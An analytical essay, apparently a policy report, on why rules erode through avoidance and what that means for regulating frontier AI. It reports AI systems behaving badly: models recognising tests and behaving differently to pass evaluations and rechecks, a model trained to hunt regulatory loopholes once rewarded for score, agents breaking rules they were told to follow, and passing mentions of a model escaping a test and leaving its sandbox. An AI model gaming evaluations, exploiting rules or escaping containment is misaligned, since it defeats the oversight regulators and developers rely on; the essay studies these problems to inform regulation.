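Gujarat's rechecks would be harder to copy for AI. Engineering colleges there could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure it the same way. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards, so the developer would have to preserve them. The second evaluator could then find out whether the first had skipped a test or misreported a result.

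Unannounced rechecks would help less with AI models than they did with plants in Gujarat. The plants knew when an auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment for the day, but they had no warning of the rechecks. Evaluators can also surprise an AI company, but a model that recognises it is being tested may change its behaviour and pass both the original test and the recheck. To detect this, evaluators would need records of the model's ordinary work, including its work inside the company.

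## Language models that search for loopholes

KPMG needed tax specialists to design its shelters, and Nvidia needed engineers to redesign the A100. Such specialists are scarce and expensive, which probably keeps all but the largest firms from getting around many rules. If language models can do part of this work, more firms may look for ways around a rule and find them sooner after it takes effect.

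### Rewarding a model for results under a rule

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked. The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with its own rules and scoring method. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation, such as the American rules on drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes. They planted loopholes in another 20, then made the remaining 20 by rewriting those as invented worlds.

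They trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning. Each round had five steps:

1. Qwen read the regulation and the scoring scheme, and wrote six plans for getting a high score.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each plan to a fixed list of actions and calculated a score from preset rules about their effects. Qwen saw neither the list nor those rules.
3. A plan that broke a patch (a rule added in an earlier round) or was malformed earned nothing. Any other plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank among the six.
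4. Training made Qwen more likely to write plans like the ones that had earned most.
5. The system turned each successful loophole into a new patch, which Qwen saw in the next round.

After ten rounds, Gemini compared the successful plans with the real amendments. A loophole counted as rediscovered if a plan exploited the weakness that an amendment had closed. Human annotators checked 100 of these comparisons and agreed with Gemini on 93.

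On average, Qwen rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes in the real regulations. Four other open models found 46% to 52%. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring scheme by up to 20 delayed the first success but hardly changed the share of loopholes found. This fits the first section's cost model, in which a heavier penalty does not deter a firm that keeps to the letter of the rule. Qwen often refused when the researchers told it outright to find a loophole, but almost never when they asked only for a high score.

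### What happened after the patches

The researchers continued training for 100 rounds in five of the real settings. Qwen kept finding new loopholes, between 12 and 65 per setting. Some later plans followed the wording of the patches but used the same trick. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching does not reach a stable point, because many patches address the visible result but not the mechanism behind it.

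Their figures also allow a more hopeful reading. In each run, the highest score came by about the halfway point, so later loopholes were worth less. In four of the five settings, no plan in the final round passed. The patches may have worked, or there may have been so many that they left little room for any plan, including honest ones.

### Did the model remember the loopholes?

The real loopholes had appeared in news reports and policy documents, which were probably part of Qwen's training text. A copy of Qwen without the reward training, which wrote 60 plans in one go with no patches, found 53.75% of the loopholes. The reward training therefore added only 7.5 percentage points.

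| Share of known loopholes found | Untrained Qwen, 60 plans | Trained Qwen, 60 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Real regulations | 53.75% | 61.25% |
| Planted loopholes, realistic settings | 44.15% | 51.95% |
| Planted loopholes, invented worlds | 60.60% | 52.10% |

The invented worlds are the best test of whether Qwen relied on memory, because it cannot have read about their laws. It found more than half of the loopholes in them, so it did not need to remember a particular law. But another language model wrote these worlds around ten familiar types of loophole, and Qwen may have recognised the types. The trained version also did worse than the untrained one in the invented worlds, which weakens the claim that reward training drives the discoveries.

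In the drug-patent setting, Qwen's first plans matched a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, and later plans matched a practice that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013. Still later plans matched loopholes that only unpassed bills would close. Liu and colleagues treat these loopholes as evidence of novelty, but the bills were also public.

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), gives better evidence that models can find new strategies. The researchers collected 36 real American tax shelters. For each one, they gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the client's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working strategy in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. Models that had memorised the shelters would have done much better. One of o1-preview's strategies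 appeared to be new, because the researchers found no trace of it in court decisions or tax documents.

### A simulation without courts

Liu and colleagues' simulation has no judges and no anti-abuse doctrine, and a patch applies only to later plans, so a plan that satisfied the wording kept its score. A real tax authority can challenge an arrangement years later and take back the savings, as the IRS did with many users of Son of BOSS. The simulation in effect sets q, the chance in the cost model of having to comply after all, close to zero, so it probably overstates how often such plans would succeed. The researchers present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real damage. Still, the real loopholes in the test had caused enough trouble for authorities to close them.

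Blair-Stanek and colleagues call a tax strategy "viable" if it has a reasonable basis in law, which may protect a client who discloses it from penalties, and "correct" only if it would survive in court. Models were poor at telling sound strategies from unsound ones. When the researchers changed one step in each of 36 shelters so that the shelter could not work, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 of them viable and OpenAI's o3 called 12 viable. Newer models are probably better at this, but a firm that relied on models like these would still have to pay an expert to check the results.

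### Clearer rules and firms near the limit

Some governments have experimented with publishing rules as computer code so that firms can automatically check whether they comply. Firms could use the same code to check thousands of possible arrangements and pick the cheapest one that passes. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated what might follow.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. A firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. It learns by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It estimates the value of each strategy in each situation and updates the estimate after seeing the result. Its reward is profit minus compliance costs, expected penalties, the cost of changing strategy and damage to its reputation. Firms also copy profitable competitors.

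The rule sets a limit on risk, initially 0.58. A firm counts as just inside the limit if its actual risk is no more than 0.045 below it. The table compares five kinds of regulation, with harm to consumers measured on an artificial scale.

| Regulation | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 |
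| Machine-readable rule, updated when harm or clustering rises | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rule, regulator also uses Q-learning | 0.382 | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated, with random audit margins and an outcome check | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Making the rule machine-readable increased both clustering and harm. Ordinary updating reduced harm slightly but barely changed clustering, because firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator did better but changed the rules more than ten times as much as ordinary updating did.

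The last design randomly varied how close a firm could come to the limit before attracting an audit, without increasing the expected number of audits. It also triggered a review when there were signs of harm, even if the firm was formally within the limit. This outcome check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a separate test, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random margins raised it only to 0.179.

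All the parameters are invented, including the profit and harm from each strategy, so the figures are not estimates of how real firms behave. The model also assumes that machine-readable rules help firms to adjust and copy each other faster, so the result follows partly from that assumption. When the only change was a more precise measurement of risk, the share of firms just inside the limit was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when all the assumed effects applied. The model does not include courts or lobbyists.

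The vague rule led to about as little harm as the most elaborate design, though the model leaves out the burden that uncertainty places on honest firms. The outcome check also depends on the regulator being able to see the harm. In frontier AI, that might work for fraud by users of a public chatbot, but it would work much less well for an AI model that a developer uses only internally.

### What cheaper avoidance changes

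Fleischer counted transaction costs among the limits on avoidance, and AI could reduce these costs. Suppose a small firm would spend 100 to comply with a rule or 90 to avoid it, mostly on advisers' fees. If it tries avoidance, there is a 0.2 chance that it has to comply after all. Assume the penalty is high enough to rule out evasion.

| | Comply | Avoid | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 + 20 = 110 | Comply |
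| AI halves the cost of avoidance | 100 | 45 + 20 = 65 | Avoid |
| AI halves both costs | 50 | 45 + 10 = 55 | Comply |

A large firm whose avoidance cost started at only 10 would choose avoidance in all three cases. Cheap legal search would therefore affect small and mid-sized firms most. Leading AI developers can already afford the best lawyers, so they mainly gain speed. A model can suggest a new corporate structure or chip design in minutes, but the firm still has to build it, which limits that gain.

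### Who can search first

Firms can search for loopholes in private, discard their failures and act on a single success. They also know their own business better than any regulator does. Legislatures negotiate in public and move slowly. Congress, for example, took three years to change the time limit that had let some investors in the Son of BOSS tax shelter keep their savings.

A regulator can search for loopholes in a rule before adopting it. Liu and colleagues suggest testing draft laws with their method and having human experts check the findings. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 of their tax shelters with IRS researchers but published only five, to help the tax authority more than its opponents.

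A new law has no past loopholes that a model could have seen in training, so the 61.25% figure is a poor guide to how well such tests would work. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, used a test closer to the real task. Lawyers introduced flaws into existing statutes through small changes, such as narrowing a definition so that a ban no longer covered conduct it was meant to stop. Six models then reviewed the altered texts as if for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points.

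The models dated from mid-2025 and each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a current model might do far better, though it would be hard to say how much better in general. Finck (2026) argues in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* that no existing benchmark can show whether models perform the interpretive reasoning at the core of legal work.

Testing a draft also helps only if the drafters are unaware of a gap and would close it if they knew. The capital saving from conduits, for example, was public knowledge before American regulators made the exemption permanent. A model could have pointed out what SB 53's definition of an incident would miss, but legislators would still have had to agree on a wider one.

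### Automated compliance

AI may also make it cheaper to comply with rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI agents to run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and track changes in the law. They accept that some burdens would remain, since an agent cannot, for example, guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a developer releases a model's weights. Automation may therefore do little to reduce the delay and disclosure that probably give frontier developers the most reason to avoid a rule.

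O'Keefe and Frazier propose laws that take effect only when an official finds that a tool can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. In their example, the tool must determine whether a model is dangerous enough for the law to cover it, with error rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per model. This would protect small firms from a costly law that came too early. They acknowledge that the danger might arrive before the tool does. They expect the promise of a market to encourage companies to build the tool. However, the companies best able to build it may be the developers that the law would cover, and they would have a reason to delay building it.

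Regulators, too, could use AI to compare many versions of a rule or to answer firms' questions almost instantly. Fast answers would help honest firms, but they would also let other firms ask about one arrangement after another until they found the limit of what the rule allows, the behaviour that worried Xufeng He.

An AI agent may break the rules it is supposed to apply. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as company purchasing assistants. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between models, and including the rule in a model's instructions was not enough to make the model comply. Aithos, which offers a free tool for testing AI agents, reports average compliance rates between 7% and 54% across twelve models. In its simulations, an agent can reach its goal only by breaking EU law, so the results give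 little evidence of how often agents break the law in ordinary work.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that firms using an approved tool could face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. They would deny these benefits to a firm that manipulated the tool or gave it incomplete information. To enforce that condition, a regulator would need to know what the firm had left out. German supervisors approved banks' risk models on similar terms, and the models' estimates were still too low.

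## What separates the rules that lasted from those that eroded

Britain's stamp duty dates from 1694, while Sweden's tax on securities trading lasted less than eight years. The table compares them with the other main cases.

| Rule | What it measured | Who held the information | Adaptation | Time to erosion | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish transaction tax | Trades through Swedish brokers; listed instruments | Brokers and exchanges | London brokers, untaxed debt, forwards | Shares: a few years; bonds: one week | Lower rates, then abolition | Ended in 1991 |
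| British stamp duty | Change of legal owner | Share registrars | Contracts for difference, depositary receipts | Slow leakage | Entry charge on receipts, lower rates | Lasted |
| Regulation Q | Interest on bank deposits | Public | Money market funds | Under ten years once inflation rose | New accounts, phase-out | Savings caps ended in 1986 |
| Tax rules used by Son of BOSS | Losses on tax returns | Investors and promoters | Artificial losses, sometimes hidden | Unclear | Notices, settlement, wider doctrine | About $4 billion recovered |
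| Danish tax on wages and interest | Payments to taxpayers | Employers and banks | Very little | None observed | None needed | About 0.3% understated |
| Offshore information treaties | Deposits, on request | Banks in havens | Move to other havens | Soon after signing | Automatic exchange | Less evasion, some shift to property |
| Basel I | Loans on the balance sheet | Public | Conduits | About ten years | Permanent exemption, later a leverage ratio | Conduits collapsed in 2007 |
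| Basel II | Estimated default risk | The bank | Low estimates | From approval | Output floor | Models kept, savings limited |
| European diesel limits | Laboratory emissions | Manufacturer | Test detection, cold-weather exception | Years before exposure | Road tests | Stricter checks |
| Gujarat pollution limits | Auditors' readings | Plant and its auditor | False readings | Unclear | Random assignment, rechecks | False reports down about 80% |
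| US chip controls | Chip performance | Public for design, buyers for use | Redesign, resale, rental | One to five months | New limits, remote-access rule | Leaky but costly for China |
| EU compute threshold | Training operations | Developer | None proven | Roughly two years for a tenfold efficiency gain | Designation, review | Unsettled |
| SB 53 incident reports | Incidents of defined kinds | Developer | None needed | First major gap after seven months | Suit under older laws | Unsettled |

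Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Researchers study rules that work without incident less often, so the table can't be used to estimate how many rules erode.

In the first section's cost model, a firm complies only if evasion and avoidance would both cost it more than compliance. Six conditions might bring this about. Basing a rule on a fact that is hard to move or relabel raises the cost of avoidance, A. Outside reports raise the chance of detection, p, and heavier fines raise the penalty, F. A broad standard and quick revision both raise q, the chance that a firm which avoids a rule has to comply after all. Staff and political support help a regulator keep p and q high.

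### Facts that are hard to move or relabel

Stamp duty is the best evidence for this condition, because buyers of British shares need legal title and can get it only by registering. A tax that depends on the form of a payment is much easier to avoid. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes how British financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll tax, by paying bonuses in shares, which were exempt and which staff could sell at once. When the government taxed payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but was not traded on one.

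But basing a rule on a fact that is hard to relabel protects it from only one kind of avoidance. Nvidia did not need to disguise the speed of its chips, because it could sell slightly different ones. The fact can also stop being a good sign of the danger over time, as training compute does when training becomes more efficient.

### Reports from people with no stake in the answer

Danish wage reports strongly support the second condition. The banks and law firms in Son of BOSS are evidence against it, because they knew what was happening and said nothing. Gujarat's auditors also came from outside the plants they inspected, but many reported false figures.

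A rule seems to last when the outsider does not gain from silence or a false report. Those banks, law firms and auditors did gain, but a Danish employer normally does not. Reports also need to arrive automatically, which they did not under the 2009 treaties with tax havens.

### What real penalty caps can deter

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. If compliance would cost a developer $10 million, breaking the law once would save it $9 million even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. With a fine that large, evading the same $10 million cost stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds about 0.8% (10 ÷ 1,200).

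The table shows the lowest chance of detection that would deter a single violation. New York's cap for repeat violations is $3 million.

| Cost of compliance | $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty | $1.2 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 50% | 17% | 0.04% |
| $10 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 0.8% |
| $100 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 8.3% |
| $1 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 83% |

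The bottom row is relevant to leading developers because delaying a flagship model could cost them far more than running the tests. The table also assumes the maximum fine. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of that fine, the 0.8% becomes 8.3%.

Other consequences can make a low cap more effective than it looks. If a court counted 20 separate violations, the total fine under SB 53 would be $20 million, and a detection chance above 50% would deter the developer with compliance costs of $10 million. If the developer faced a single $1 million fine but also lost $50 million of business through bad publicity, a chance of about 20% would be enough. An injunction, such as the one California is seeking against OpenAI, could force the developer to comply anyway, so it would save little by breaking the law.

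The KPMG memo is direct evidence that penalties matter, since its author compared the fine with the fee and found the fine trivial. But Volkswagen cheated despite the risk of criminal charges, perhaps because it did not expect anyone to test its cars on the road.

### Rules, standards and certainty

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards mainly by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers must decide their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because firms must predict how a court will apply them and the court must then decide what they require.

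Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models costs $20 million to write and $1 million each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $4 million per use. The standard is cheaper after five uses ($22 million against $25 million), but the rule is cheaper after seven ($27 million against $30 million). Frontier AI has few developers, which favours a standard, but each of them makes many decisions that the law might cover, which favours a rule. However, a rule that lawmakers must rewrite every year loses much of its cost advantage.

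Kaplow adds that firms are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose content a court will supply later, if they can easily find out what the rule requires. He also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed the law is. A rule can be simple, such as a speed limit, and a court applying a standard can consider many circumstances.

His analysis assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption and find that standards then allow strategic behaviour that rules avoid. For example, a developer that could easily afford thorough tests might run only a few, hoping that a court would later find thorough testing impractical.

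McBarnet, who interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators about avoidance, is much more sceptical of rules. She argues that companies can use precise wording as "recipes for avoidance". Her best example comes from research on company accounts with Christopher Whelan. British law in 1985 required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. A company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could take half the shares, give its bank the other half, and have each shareholder appoint half the directors. If the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, the parent controlled every decision, but the company was not legally a subsidiary. Well-known British companies used such arrangements in the 1980s to keep debts and losses out of their group accounts.

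McBarnet and Whelan also doubt that rules provide the certainty their supporters expect. Picciotto (2005), in *Constructing Compliance*, quotes their view that law is "complex and elusive, open to different interpretations", especially when applied to particular facts. He adds that trying to cover every contingency creates new uncertainty by making the law too complex. In an informal survey, he asked colleagues about one of the most basic rules in income tax, which expenses an employee can deduct, and even tax researchers gave significantly different answers.

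McBarnet's account of what happened next does not favour standards, although these arguments seem to. In 1989, Parliament replaced the definition of a subsidiary with a broad one based on whether the parent exercised control in practice. Companies responded with joint ventures split equally between two owners, who each claimed that neither was in control and kept the venture's debts out of their accounts. A new accounting standard, which took nine years and four drafts to complete, required companies to report the substance of a transaction and not just its legal form. By then, companies had demanded so much guidance that the standard came with detailed examples, which some treated as new rules to work around.

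Regulators also hesitated to use their broad powers. The panel that enforced the accounting standards could require a company to depart from a specific rule if following it would give a misleading picture. By 2001 the panel had never used this power to stop creative accounting, and it had used the new substance standard only once, against a small company. Its chairman considered the powers draconian, and officials feared that losing in court would encourage others. One told McBarnet and Whelan, "A daft judge can kill a standard." McBarnet accepts that uncertainty about an unused power may still make companies cautious, but they will probably grow bolder if regulators never use it.

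Her interviews show how companies avoid standards but not how often they succeed. Standards did better against Son of BOSS, because American courts already had doctrines that could defeat it. California's lawsuit will test whether a general consumer law can reach conduct that SB 53's definitions missed. The EU Act's duty to reduce systemic risk could narrow in the way McBarnet describes if providers come to treat following the voluntary Code of Practice as all the duty requires.

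*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with principles for frontier AI and adding more rules as knowledge improves, provided there is close oversight by regulators and outsiders and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise. SB 53 follows only part of that advice, because it gives developers the freedom of a principle-based law but gives the state no power to inspect them.

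Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is less certain given that the German bank supervisors reviewed the banks' models closely and still approved estimates that were too low. If regulators cannot reliably judge what companies do, a few simple limits may be safer, even if they soon become dated.

### Speed, staff and political support

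Quick revision matters most when a rule measures something that firms can easily change. The strongest evidence for it is the A800 chip, which Nvidia sold in China for about eleven months before the American government changed the rule. A faster response would have kept many chips out. Ordinary updating did little in Xufeng He's simulation, however, where firms adjusted as the limit changed. Danish wage reporting has lasted without the tax authority and employers repeatedly adapting to each other, and stamp duty has kept the same basic design for centuries.

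A rule that officials can change quickly is also a better target for lobbying. American bank regulators needed no new law to make the conduit exemption permanent in 2004. The Commission could use its power to amend the compute threshold to keep up with technology, but France and Germany could also lobby it for a higher limit for their own companies.

Staff help most where someone has to investigate, as with an AI model that escaped from a test. More staff would clearly have helped when the IRS lost tax on 71 Son of BOSS returns because it ran out of time, and when one American export officer could not inspect all the data centres in Southeast Asia. But expert staff did not prevent the errors in the German banks' models, and Denmark's tax authority does not need many auditors to check wages that employers have already reported.

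Political support for a rule may depend partly on how much revenue it raises. Britain's stamp duty on shares raised £830 million in one year, so abolishing it meant giving up revenue. Sweden's tax on bonds and bills raised only about 3% of what the finance ministry had expected, which must have made it easier to abandon. Revenue doesn't guarantee survival, however, since Sweden also abandoned its tax on shares, which raised about 2.2 billion kronor in 1989. A safety rule for AI raises almost nothing, and voters do not notice the accidents it prevents. Support for such rules may therefore rise after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face and fade before the next one.

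### Why honesty has to pay

Regulators can also try to make honesty profitable. In 1982 the economists David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out how to regulate a monopoly when only the monopoly knows its costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the theory in 1986 to a firm that can lower its costs by working harder. Both pairs found that a regulator who wants the truth from a better-informed firm must let it keep some gain, which economists call an information rent.

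Suppose a government pays developers to run a safety-testing programme. The programme costs an efficient developer $10 million and an inefficient one $20 million, and only the developer knows which kind it is. If the government asks, both will say $20 million, and the efficient one will make $10 million. The government can do better by offering a choice:

- $15 million for the full programme
- $10 million for half the programme, which costs each developer half as much

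The inefficient developer takes the second offer and breaks even, because it would lose $5 million on the first. The efficient developer would gain $5 million from either offer, so adding a dollar to the first is enough to make it choose the full programme. The government has halved the information rent, but it gets only half the testing from the inefficient developer. Baron and Myerson's solution has the same trade-off between paying rents and accepting less from the high-cost firm.

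In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator observes a firm's final cost but not the effort the firm made to reduce it. An efficient firm chooses a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves. A less efficient firm chooses a contract that refunds more of its costs, which gives it less reason to economise.

AI regulators seldom pay developers, but they can offer faster approval, fewer inspections or lower penalties for self-reported mistakes. The IRS similarly waived the settlement penalty for Son of BOSS investors who had already disclosed the transaction. Such offers work only if a firm that lies would be worse off accepting them. Basel II did not meet this condition, because a bank that underestimated its risks got a lower capital requirement and gave up very little in return.

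The theory also depends on the regulator keeping its word. If a developer reports an incident in return for leniency and a different agency then sues over the incident, other developers will expect less benefit from reporting honestly. Promising leniency for everything would be worse, since a company could behave recklessly and then confess. A regulator could offer leniency only for incidents that the company reported promptly and had taken reasonable steps to prevent.

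### Licences that non-compliant providers would not seek

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) applies this approach to AI providers. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which caps its earnings according to evidence of how its model behaves. The regulator designs the licences so that a compliant provider can expect to make a profit and a non-compliant one cannot expect to recover the fee, so a rational non-compliant provider stays out of the market.

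In one experiment, the fee is 15 and any licence can pay at most 250. The simplest licence would pay 250 if the model passed a statistical test and nothing if it failed. A provider breaks even if its chance of passing is 15 ÷ 250, or 6%, so non-compliant models must pass the test no more than 6% of the time. A provider whose compliant model had a 50% chance of passing would expect to earn 125 before the fee. The regulator doesn't have to know in advance which providers comply.

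The experiment used a licence that grew as evidence accumulated. Two models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. In the training data, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. One model was trained to depend less on the background, and after an initial 300 samples its licence grew to the maximum of 250. The other model often relied on the background and never earned back its fee.

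Singh and colleagues prove that such licences can exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. (Formally, the set of non-compliant distributions of evidence must be closed and convex.) Suppose the law requires at least 80% accuracy for men and for women separately. One model scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of them at random will average 82.5% for each group and pass, without improving either model. Laws that list separate requirements typically have this problem.

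The regulator could treat every such mixture as non-compliant, but it would then reject some compliant providers whose results look the same. Or it could replace the separate minimums with a single weighted average, which is easier to enforce but could hide poor results for one group. It is also debatable whether the mixture counts as cheating, because if legislators cared only about average accuracy for each group, the provider has given them what they wanted.

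These licences would be hard to use for the most serious frontier risks. They require a developer to know whether its model complies, but the developer may not know what the model can do. They also require evidence that reflects real use, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. And a licence that limits revenue has little effect on a model that the developer uses only internally.

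### Registering models and making buyers check

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a simpler first step, which she developed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data they used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. The model would not have to meet any safety standard. The aim is to let officials see what exists before they decide what else to regulate.

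Business customers could be penalized for buying access to an unregistered model, much as employers can be for failing to check that a new employee has the right to work. This would give many companies, including customers of foreign developers, a reason to check. The government could also quickly stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Buyers would need a way to confirm that a registration was still valid, perhaps each time their software called the model.

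Buyers could confirm that a developer had registered a model but not that the developer's disclosures were true. They know far less about a model's training than a Danish employer knows about its wage bill. A model that a developer uses only internally has no buyers, so registration at deployment would cover it only if the requirement extended to internal use.

Hadfield writes that the United States has no registration system specifically for AI. But New York's RAISE Act will require developers to register when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026).

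She also proposes, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the outcome, such as no added risk of a biological weapon, and the private regulators would compete to design tests that achieve it. This could bring in expertise that governments lack. But each developer would choose its own regulator, as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, so the government would have to check the private regulators' results closely.

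### Which outsiders could report on developers

Several groups outside a developer's management already hold part of the information that a regulator needs.

| Source | What it could report | What it usually cannot see | Its interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Chip-hours that a customer used | What the chips computed | Earns money from the developer |
| Chipmaker | Who bought chips, and how many | Later resale and use | Wants more sales |
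| Business customer | Faults in a released model | Internal models | Depends on its supplier |
| Victim of an attack | The intrusion and its traces | Which developer's model was responsible | Opposed to the developer's |
| Employee | Tests, incidents and internal use | Work in other teams | Pay, shares and future jobs |

In AI, cloud companies are the closest equivalent to Danish employers. Schuett and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim for a "know-your-customer" scheme, which would require compute providers to identify their customers, much as banks must. Cloud companies also have a reason to record usage accurately, because they bill for it, and hiding chip-hours would normally mean hiding revenue.

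Officials could use a cloud company's records to roughly check a developer's figures. At the efficiency assumed earlier for DeepSeek's chips, 10^26 floating-point operations take about 84 million chip-hours, or 40,000 chips running for nearly three months. If a developer reported half that compute while its cloud company reported 84 million chip-hours, officials would have a reason to ask how the developer had used the rest. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as running experiments or serving finished models to customers.

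Some cloud companies have a conflict of interest because they also train frontier models or have invested in developers that do. When a developer owns its data centres, the chipmaker's sales records are the nearest substitute, but they show only how much computing power the developer could have used, not how much it did. A regulator could compare these records with the developer's electricity bills, which would at least show whether the chips were in use.

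Victims have the strongest reason to report, and Hugging Face's disclosure brought the July attack to light, but victims' reports come after the harm. Employees are the only group in the table likely to learn of an internal problem before it affects anyone else. They may not report it, though, and they personally bear the consequences if they do.

### What is different about frontier AI

There are few frontier developers, and they need chips that only a few companies design and data centres that are hard to hide. A regulator could assign several full-time inspectors to each developer, which no tax authority could do for each taxpayer. But with so few developers, each is important enough to get a hearing from ministers, and its inspectors may come to share its outlook.

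AI also changes faster than anything else in the table, except perhaps the chips it runs on. Danish officials can use the same definition of a wage for decades, but the meaning of a compute figure can change within two years. Regulators will therefore need to revise AI reporting systems regularly, even if nobody tries to avoid them.

The hardest difference to overcome is that some of the most important facts cannot yet be measured. An employer knows what it paid in wages, but nobody knows how likely a new model is to help someone build a biological weapon, so neither outside reports nor heavier penalties can supply that figure. For now, regulators can more reliably check whether a developer ran a test, how many chip-hours a training run took and whether an agent left its sandbox, though a developer could report all of these accurately and still release a dangerous model.
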